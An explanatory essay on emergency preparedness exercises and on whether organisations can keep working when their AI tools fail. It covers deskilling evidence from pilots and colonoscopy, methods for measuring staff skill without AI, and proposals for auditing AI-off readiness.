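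Britain had more time after Exercise Cygnus, its pandemic influenza exercise of October 2016. More than 950 people took part over three days, working from their normal offices where possible and communicating by phone and email. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concludes that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, and lists 22 detailed lessons. For example, the National Health Service planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could cope.

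Accounts of what happened next conflict. In October 2020, a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2020), a site that republishes parliamentary records, claimed that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. The *Module 1 report* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, was published in July 2024. It finds that many lessons from Britain's exercises were recorded but never acted on, or were forgotten. The board responsible for following up on influenza planning went more than a year without meeting, until 23 January 2020.

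Both accounts could be partly right, because "acted on" is a weak claim. A department can act on a warning about social care by issuing guidance without adding any beds. The government did follow up some lessons. For example, Cygnus had left out primary care, including family doctors, so the NHS sponsored a separate exercise on it, called Pica, in September 2018. But Pica was another exercise, and the government needed more capacity as well as more findings.

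Timing was part of the problem in the United States. Crimson Contagion, the federal influenza exercise that exposed shortages of protective equipment, was the last stage in a series that began in January 2019, according to the City of Chicago (2019). In the final scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill. Officials drafted a report in October 2019 and finished it in January 2020. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

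Some of the findings needed only a decision, although nobody could have built new mask factories in the five months between August and January. A copy of Wikipedia's article on Knowledge (XXG) lists, among the key findings, that participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what. Officials could have settled that in the autumn at very little cost. Organisers should therefore pass on urgent findings within days instead of holding them for the final report.

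### What Britain has changed since

The Inquiry criticised the exercises themselves as well as the lack of follow-up. None had simulated a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, so nobody had practised mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency services and councils, had taken part in Cygnus. Officials had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves". Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* adds that turnover among ministers and civil servants had erased much of the memory of past exercises.

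The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made ten recommendations, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body responsible for preparedness. It also wanted outside experts to challenge the planning of exercises, and ministers to check that lessons from each exercise were acted on rather than left until the next. The Inquiry believed that Britain would have been far better prepared for COVID-19 if such a system had existed in 2019 and officials had properly acted on earlier lessons. This is likely, though nobody can say how many deaths better preparation would have prevented.

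The first exercise since the Inquiry's report was Exercise Pegasus, which the government called the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Thousands of people took part, from every government department and all four nations. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) gives the main dates as 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, and the imaginary disease as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The first day covered the virus's emergence, the second covered attempts to contain it, and the third covered efforts to limit the harm. Pegasus corrected two faults of Cygnus by starting at the beginning of the outbreak and using a disease other than influenza. The government announced the dates in advance, so participants had time to update their plans.

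It is too early to say what Pegasus revealed. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 and has promised a full report for the winter. It has already used early findings in a new strategy, which ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026) dates to 25 March 2026. National Health Executive lists some of the measures:

- a draft law giving ministers options for different kinds of disease
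- better services for mass testing and contact tracing
- larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment
- common standards for data

These measures address real weaknesses from 2020, but without the full report outsiders cannot yet tell which of them respond to failures in Pegasus, or whether the government left out awkward findings. The strategy runs to 2030 and, according to the UK government, is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Nine years passed between Cygnus and Pegasus, but if the government keeps to the new timetable, it will hold the next exercise by autumn 2028. That would be a good time to check whether the new testing services work.

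### Do exercises improve performance at all?

Despite this record, the response to Katrina suggests that exercises are not a waste of money. Rescue teams used a method from the Hurricane Pam workshops. They took people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground, and others were supposed to take them on to medical centres. Thousands of people reached safety this way, but the onward transport often failed because nobody had arranged the buses, and some people waited for days without food or water.

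The president of the company that ran the workshops told the Senate they had saved lives. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but FEMA's former head of response also thought things would have gone worse without them. The Senate's inquiry reached a similar view and found it regrettable that officials had not finished the work sooner.

Cygnus also prompted officials to draft a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which they could quickly adapt when the government needed emergency powers in 2020. Netflix's failovers became much faster as the company practised them and made repairs, but the repairs probably account for most of the improvement. The small study of New York clinics found no significant improvement after repeated drills.

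Comparing organisations that exercise often with those that don't would not show whether exercises help, because a well-run hospital is more likely both to hold exercises and to handle emergencies well. A trial like the one in Gujarat could give better evidence. A health department could randomly choose half of its hospitals to hold a full exercise this year and the other half to wait until next year, then send all of them a surprise patient between the two rounds. It could also give only some hospitals money for repairs, to find out how much an exercise achieves without it.

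### Why a finding should stay open until a retest

After most exercises, somebody lists the findings, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and marks it as closed when the owner reports that the work is done. Closing a finding this way shows that somebody acted on it, but not that the problem is gone.

Suppose an exercise produces 20 findings, and each repair has an 80% chance of working. If the organisation closes each finding when its owner reports that the repair is done, it will have an average of four unsolved problems that everyone believes are solved. If it retests each repair before closing the finding, and the retests catch 90% of failed repairs, that average falls to 0.4.

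The retest has to recreate the conditions that exposed the fault. The table gives possible retests for some of the findings above.

| Finding | Paper evidence of a repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans lacks buses and drivers for an evacuation | A signed contract with a bus company | On an unannounced day, ask for the names of 1,200 available drivers and have a random sample bring their buses to the pick-up points |
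| Social care may not be able to take hospital patients | New national guidance | Ask a random sample of care homes how many patients they could take today, and send someone to check beds and staffing |
| Federal agencies are unsure who is in charge | A chart of responsibilities | Give officials from each agency a new scenario and see whether they all name the same person |
| Gas plants fail in extreme cold | A completed winter checklist | Start a random sample of plants on a freezing morning and run them at full output |

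Someone other than the owner of the repair should decide whether it passed the retest, for the same reason that factories should not choose their own auditors. Budgets should include the retest from the start. Otherwise it may never happen, like the Hurricane Pam session that FEMA could not afford.

In June 2025 the UK government (2025) marked as closed the Inquiry's recommendation to publish reports on the country's preparedness. Recommendations like this need no retest, because anyone can check whether the reports appear. A recommendation about hospital capacity should be closed only after a retest.

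Some findings are also impossible to retest in full, such as a warning that hospitals would be overwhelmed in a pandemic. The organisation can test parts of the repair, but it should record the finding as partly closed and say which parts remain untested. An accurate list of findings will therefore always include some open items, and if a minister or chief executive insists on seeing none, staff are likely to report less honestly.

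### Publication and secrecy

The main argument for publishing test results is that the people who need to act on them may not have run the test. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020. It learned about Alice, an earlier exercise on dangerous infectious diseases, only in 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. Private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from Cygnus either.

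Publication also puts pressure on leaders. The Cygnus report became public through a leak to The Guardian, as The London Economic reported in May 2020, after the pandemic had begun. If the public had known in 2017 that the country's plans were insufficient, ministers would have found it harder to let the follow-up board stop meeting.

There are also reasonable arguments for keeping test results secret. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list worries about liability among the barriers to useful reports on exercises. A hospital may leave a dangerous delay out of its report if a patient's lawyer could later quote it. A detailed account of which substation or password failed would also help an attacker. Publication can also weaken the test by giving managers a reason to prepare for it, which hospitals in the Danish inspection trial largely lacked.

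Organisers can meet most of these objections by giving different audiences different information. They could publish what they tested, the minimum service level, whether the fallback met it, and how many findings are still open and for how long. Organisations that would have to act in an emergency should get the full report, without staff names. Details that would help an attacker can stay secret until the fault is fixed, but only up to a deadline, because otherwise the owner could avoid embarrassment by leaving the fault unfixed.

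Publication still risks making the most candid organisation look the worst. A hospital that reports 30 faults may be safer than one that reports two. A regulator can reduce this risk by judging hospitals on how many faults they repair and how well their reports match surprise checks. Auditors in Gujarat similarly earned more for accurate readings, whether those readings were good or bad.

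## Can people still do the work by hand, and how can that be measured?

When an organisation loses its software, it often has to fall back on its staff. Staff are harder to keep ready than a generator, because people lose skills they do not use, and good software leaves them few chances to use the skills it has replaced.

Before four Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations. Afterwards, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Norwegian doctors who stopped using a similar tool showed no clear decline, so it is still uncertain how often AI weakens skills, or for how long. An employer can test its own staff by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch with and without the tool.

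### Why staff are an unusual kind of fallback

Staff's own judgement that they could still do a job by hand is poor evidence that they can, because people can lose a skill without noticing. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate.

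An organisation also loses skills when the people who have them leave. Suppose an insurer has 40 claims clerks who can all assess a claim by hand when it introduces AI. If 15% of them leave each year, about 18 will remain after five years. Their replacements may never have learned the manual method, in which case a refresher course will not be enough. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) suggests giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, to find out whether the tool is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

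Even a fully skilled team may be too small to keep up by hand. Suppose 40 clerks can process 4,000 claims a day with AI, and 3,600 arrive. By hand each clerk manages 25, so the team completes 1,000 and the backlog grows by 2,600 a day. After a five-day outage, 13,000 claims are waiting. Once the AI returns, the team can process only 400 claims a day beyond the new arrivals, so it needs six and a half working weeks to catch up. An AI-off test of the whole office would reveal this shortage, but testing each clerk's skill would not.

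The shortage may also be in one particular role. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example from ICLR, an AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32%. Planners who counted only reviewers would have missed the slower growth in area chairs.

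Hospitals can face several of these problems at once when their electronic records fail. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems nationwide because of a ransomware attack. Staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Paper forms let staff record new information, but did not give them the test results and medical histories stored on the computers.

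Staff may perform poorly in such an outage because they lack information or are too few, not only because they have forgotten how to work on paper. To separate these causes, a hospital would have to record the reason for each delay. A two-hour rehearsal would reveal whether staff know the procedure, but probably not how exhausted they would be in the third week of an outage.

### Which flying skills fade

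Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", including that automation can weaken the abilities it was meant to improve. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft then stalled over the Atlantic. The accident report listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the contributing causes.

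Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but their recent practice was uneven:

- Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on. (A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer.)
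- Two at least sometimes practised with both off.
- None practised navigating without the flight computer.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival and approach to the airport, turning off the automation made no statistically significant difference to how often they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude. They had more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight in their heads, such as working out the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. In the hand-flying tests, the average miss was always under 1,000 feet.

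One result suggests that losing part of a system can be harder to handle than losing all of it. Pilots who had to abandon a landing missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 when the autopilot and flight director were both off. An organisation that tests only a complete loss of its tools could overlook this problem.

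Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they could not measure a decline. They also tested only 16 pilots, all volunteers. However, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues summarise, in which researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

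Supervising a machine may not be enough to keep these mental skills. During the simulator flights, researchers asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that staff who approve an AI system's answers all day are practising the work.

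A larger study was less reassuring about hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights each month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that lack of practice caused the whole gap. It also does not contradict the simulator study. Casner and colleagues counted errors of more than 10 knots or 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within those limits. Whether that counts as losing the skill depends on the minimum service level.

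### What happened when doctors worked without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. They used it only on some days, which let researchers see how doctors performed without it.

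*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI's arrival. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

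The study was observational, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up 74% from 795. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, and the new patients might have had fewer adenomas.

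The detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was, because the doctors who worked without it had become worse. But if workload or the mix of patients had changed, detection could have fallen in examinations with and without AI even if doctors had lost no skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

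*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study. A more recent trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

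| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but the margin of error is wide. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last periods were 17 months apart on average, so growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed that study as reassuring.

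Both the Polish and the Norwegian results could be right, because the Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using the tool. That would be good news for medicine in general, but if an organisation suddenly lost its AI, patients on the first day would still get the weaker performance. An average over several months could hide a bad first week. Researchers could find out whether and how quickly the harm fades by reporting detection week by week after the tool is gone.

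### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

An employer that knows skills fade can pay for practice, but it has less reason to do so as its tools improve. Gan and Gan simulated this choice for an organisation that checks work for errors using both staff and an automated checker that is out of action 20% of the time. Staff lose 15% of their specialist skill each period. The organisation decides how much routine work to leave for them as practice and how much training to buy, taking into account the full cost of every error it misses.

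The table compares three checkers, with each organisation starting after a long spell without interruptions. Staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work throughout.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
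| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, almost no errors get through on a normal day, so better-skilled staff would catch very few more. The organisation therefore stops paying for practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, while people with no specialist training would catch 12.6%. The organisation foresaw this and judged the risk worth taking.

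Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker did better on average, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But during interruptions it missed 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst checker. An organisation that can't tolerate errors during an interruption needs a separate rule for them.

Requiring people to always keep enough skill to catch half of all errors without the checker may be affordable. Gan and Gan calculated that this would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker, which would still pay less than half as much in total as the organisation with the worst. In this example, the sensible policy is to buy the better checker and spend part of the saving on practice.

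These figures come from invented parameters and are not estimates of any real workplace. The general result also depends on the tool and the staff being able to substitute for each other. If only an expert can interpret a tool's results, a better version could make expertise more valuable. Another assumption is that the organisation pays for all the harm it causes. If an organisation with the intermediate checker paid for only 30% of the harm, it would keep less skill and catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed.

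Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a different simulation to study compulsory practice. In their model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than no requirement. This result depends on the model and is not evidence that 20% is the right amount. To set the rate of forgetting, they treated the whole fall in the Polish detection rate as lost skill. They acknowledge that fitting one number from each field cannot test the model.

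The two simulations differ on how well people recover lost skills. Park and colleagues assume that people learn more slowly when they have little skill left, so a workforce that has lost nearly all its skill hardly recovers. Gan and Gan assume that a given amount of training adds the same amount of skill whatever the starting point, so even the weakest team makes up most of the gap within ten periods. An organisation can find out which assumption is closer to its own case by retraining a few people who have not done the job by hand for years and timing how long it takes.

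### Testing people with and without the tool

Gan and Gan also propose a way to measure an organisation's skill. Suppose a team reviews changes to a company's software with help from an automated checker. The test's organisers collect changes the team has not seen, have independent experts confirm that they are sound, and then plant a known error in half of them. Reviewers examine some changes with the checker and others without it. The planted errors should be of the kind the company most needs to catch, and the organisers must remove them before anyone installs the software.

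Counting the errors caught is not enough, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. The organisers also have to count false alarms, and they can combine the two rates in a measure called d-prime, written d′:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound changes wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who cannot tell good changes from bad has a d′ of 0.

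Suppose Asha catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, while Ben catches 80% and wrongly flags 30%. Asha's d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645, and Ben's is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366. Asha is better at telling errors from sound changes, and Ben catches more errors only because he flags changes more readily.

Gan and Gan give this example for the organisation with the intermediate checker:

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
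|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50.0% | 91.1% |
| Sound changes wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.645 | 2.993 |
| d′ squared | 2.71 | 8.96 |

The last row gives d′ squared because these values can be added across independent sources of evidence. Staff score 8.96 with the checker and 2.71 without it, so the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. People without specialist training score 0.25, so the staff's specialist skill contributes 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46.

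To catch 90% of errors without the checker while wrongly flagging 5% of sound changes, the staff would need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.926. Squaring this and subtracting 0.25 gives a skill of 8.31 in the same units, about 3.4 times what they have now. Going from catching half the errors to catching 90% therefore takes much more improvement than those percentages suggest.

The organisers should also score the checker alone on the same changes. If its own d′ squared is 6.25 but it adds only 4 when people use it, some of its evidence isn't improving their decisions. Reviewers may be accepting its verdicts without thinking, or the verdicts may repeat what they already knew. Part of the loss could also arise because the checker gives only a pass or fail. Repeating this test on recent work can reveal a checker that still runs but no longer catches errors, perhaps because the software has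 changed.

The test should match the outage the organisation is worried about. If the checker is likely to fail because the work has changed, the test should give reviewers unfamiliar cases. If reviewers would have to decide within an hour, the test needs a time limit, since d′ does not measure speed. If the staff and the checker rely on the same faulty reference manual, removing the checker will not expose the fault.

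### How precise is the result?

A test of this kind has a sampling error. If H is the share of errors caught and F is the share of sound changes wrongly flagged, the standard error of d′ is approximately:

√[H(1 − H) ÷ (n₁ × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (n₂ × f²)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound changes, and h and f are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). With 100 of each, a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.045. Their sum is about 0.060, and its square root is about 0.25.

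The 95% margin of error is about twice that. If a team appears to catch 50% of errors, its true rate might be anywhere from about a third to just over two-thirds at the same false-alarm rate. That range is narrow enough to show that the team falls well short of 90%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound changes, because only about five of the 100 produce a false alarm. Using 400 sound changes instead would cut the standard error to 0.16, while using 400 faulty ones would cut it only to 0.22. Sound changes are also easier to collect.

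Detecting a gradual loss of skill takes far more data. In the simulation, a team with a skill of 2.46 would lose 0.37 in one period without practice, but the standard error of d′ squared is about 0.8. To detect such a small loss reliably, the organisers would need roughly 4,000 changes of each kind in each test. It would be better to wait until the team has gone five periods without practice, when the loss would be about 1.4 and 400 changes of each kind should be enough to detect it.

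Over several years, the organisers can estimate how much skill survives from one period to the next by comparing each score with the previous one and with records of practice and training. Random error in the earlier scores makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test into two halves and using one half's score as an instrumental variable for the other's.

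### Enough skill to last until help arrives

A team that meets its target on the first day of an outage may fall below it before new training helps. Suppose the organisation needs a skill of 1, in any units, and its staff lose 10% each period. Training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. The existing staff must therefore make the decisions at the start of the outage and in each of the next three periods. If they start with a skill of K, they have:

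1. K at the start
2. 0.9 × K after one period
3. 0.81 × K after two
4. 0.729 × K after three

The last figure must be at least 1, so K must be at least 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of skill remains after each period and training takes L periods, the required starting skill is the target divided by q^(L−1).

The software team that needs 8.31 to catch 90% of errors would have to start the outage at about 11.4, which corresponds to catching 96%. If it started at exactly 90%, it would catch only about 81% by the fourth decision.

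The calculation assumes that staff learn nothing from doing the work by hand during the outage. They would probably learn something, so the required starting skill may be lower than 1.372. Training that has already started also lowers it. If enough trainees are due to qualify to add 0.1 in each of the next three periods, they exactly replace the loss, and a starting skill of 1 is enough. But a plan to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't help with the first four decisions, even if fully funded.

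The organisation can also reduce the skill it needs. It might postpone decisions, bring in outside experts or accept more false alarms. If the team from the example flagged 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, it would catch about 79% of errors without any extra skill. But staff would have to investigate 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, when they are already working more slowly.

### Rules that require practice

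Some regulators require people in dangerous jobs to keep practising, and Gan and Gan describe two US examples. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before working alone again. Operators also take a practical test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

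The reactor rules are the better model for maintaining a fallback because they combine routine practice with rehearsals of rare events, a test and a way back for people who have lapsed. The airline rule makes sure that pilots have recently handled the aircraft close to the ground. It does little to preserve the skills that faded most in the simulator study, since a pilot could make three take-offs and landings without ever navigating by hand. (Airlines train and test their pilots in other ways too.)

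Encouraging people to practise by hand without measuring the results is weaker still. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, urged airlines to include manual flying in their operations and training, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation could still fly well by hand. It was also poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had worked.

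Monitoring can also discourage the practice it is meant to protect. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's data-monitoring system. Clerks ranked by speed would have a similar reason never to turn off the AI. Employers can remove this pressure by setting aside time for unaided work and excluding that work from performance ratings, except where a mistake puts someone in danger.

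Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using automated checkers adopt the main parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that staff must catch, not on a number of hours. This is harder to administer, but a rule that counted only hours would let staff spend them all on easy cases.

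## How could readiness to operate without AI be credibly audited?

Planted errors can show how well individual employees check work without AI, but a service also depends on its records, suppliers and the number of people on duty. An organisation needs an AI-off test to find out whether the whole service would continue. No organisation appears to have published results from one, so ideas for auditing this kind of readiness are mostly proposals, supported by a few studies of individual workers and by experience with other fallbacks.

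### When people gave up AI for research

The closest thing to an AI-off test is a small diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 11 frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and excluded one who broke the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students. Participants kept diaries and gave interviews, but the researchers did not measure their output.

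Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, and one had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some lowered their standards, such as a graduate student who stopped perfecting the English in her emails. Others put work off until the study was over, and one said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week. Participants also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

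Ten people's accounts cannot show how much work an organisation would lose, but they show how a short test could mislead. If staff postpone the hardest tasks until the AI comes back, their department will seem to have coped, so the auditor has to count the postponed work.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had the same problem in a larger experiment. From August 2025 it paid 57 experienced programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

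METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers who had joined an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no time saving. METR thinks they are probably too low, because the tasks and people missing from the experiment are likely the ones AI helps most.

An invented example shows how large this error could be. Suppose an employee has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours with AI. Without it, eight take two and a half hours and the other two take 20 hours each. If she leaves those two out of the test, it will show that work takes 25% longer without AI. Over all ten tasks, the average without AI is six hours, three times as long as with it. The people being tested should therefore not choose the tasks. An auditor can instead use tasks in the order they arrive.

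### What outages and withdrawals have recorded

Real AI outages could provide better evidence, but few people seem to have measured how users performed during one. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Oh and colleagues cite news reports about how heavily workers had come to rely on AI, but these reports don't measure output.

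A longer interruption followed in June 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so on 12 June it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later.

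That episode shows how quickly a model can become unavailable, but it provides little evidence about how much organisations depend on models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have built their work around it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The same order a year after launch might have been far more disruptive.

*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of how AI affects software development, summarises research on programmers' output after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showed no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, although they closed fewer of the problems on their lists. Less experienced users improved. This is mildly reassuring, but the research covered only a short period, ChatGPT was then a few months old, and programmers could still use other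 AI tools.

Even less is known about organisations that give up an AI system for good. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women's applications. Amazon's reasons for withdrawing the tool are on public record, but there is no independently verified public account of how its recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the human skills it displaced. This is plausible, though he acknowledges that any lasting effect at Amazon is inferred.

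Organisations could fill this gap at little cost, because most already record how many cases they complete and when. After the next outage, they could compare how many cases they completed during it with the same hours in earlier weeks, and check a sample of the decisions for errors. The comparison should also cover the next few days, when staff will be doing the work they postponed. An afternoon's outage cannot show whether staff could work without AI for long, but nobody has to arrange it and staff get no warning.

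### Two proposals

Some AI safety writers have proposed a standard that a hospital or chemical plant should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in any given week. They would also measure the time to safe manual control, which is the time from losing the AI until staff are keeping the service within its safety limits. For part of a chemical plant, the target might be 30 minutes.

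The time to safe manual control shows whether the fallback starts promptly, and the 72-hour test shows whether it lasts. But the 72-hour figure is not based on outage data, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted more than six times as long. An organisation could instead set the length by how long it would need to replace the AI. If signing up another supplier and checking its product would take three weeks, the fallback has to last three weeks. Seventy-two hours is still a reasonable length for a first test, since it is long enough to involve every shift.

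Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes a framework for financial firms in Britain and Europe. A firm would list the AI systems behind each important service, then classify each system by how much the service depends on it and what could take its place. Shelby calls a system "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another AI model, "degradable" if it could fall back on a reduced service or one without AI, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. This produces four tiers:

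| Tier | Importance to the service | If the firm loses the AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Tell the board, plan for the loss and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced or non-AI service | Set a limit on disruption and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Contain the system, and watch for it becoming more important |
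| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

Shelby's most useful claim is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise doing so. For example, a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions might be in Tier 2 because its call centre could take over. If the firm later cuts the call centre's staff, it moves closer to Tier 1 even though the AI hasn't changed.

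The tiers have two weaknesses as a basis for an audit. A firm assigns them by its own judgement, so until a test confirms them they show only what the firm believes about its readiness. Tier 2 also groups firms that could work without AI with firms that could only switch to a different AI, and these would fare very differently if no AI were available.

### How to run the audit

A credible audit could combine these ideas with the lessons from generators, reserve ships and data centres. An outside body should appoint and pay the auditor, because auditors whom factories hired in Gujarat often hid bad results. The audit then has seven steps:

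1. Fix the minimum service level. Whoever oversees the service decides how many cases staff must complete without AI, how accurately, how quickly and for how many days. Urgent cases need a separate target. Otherwise staff could reach the total by choosing easy ones.

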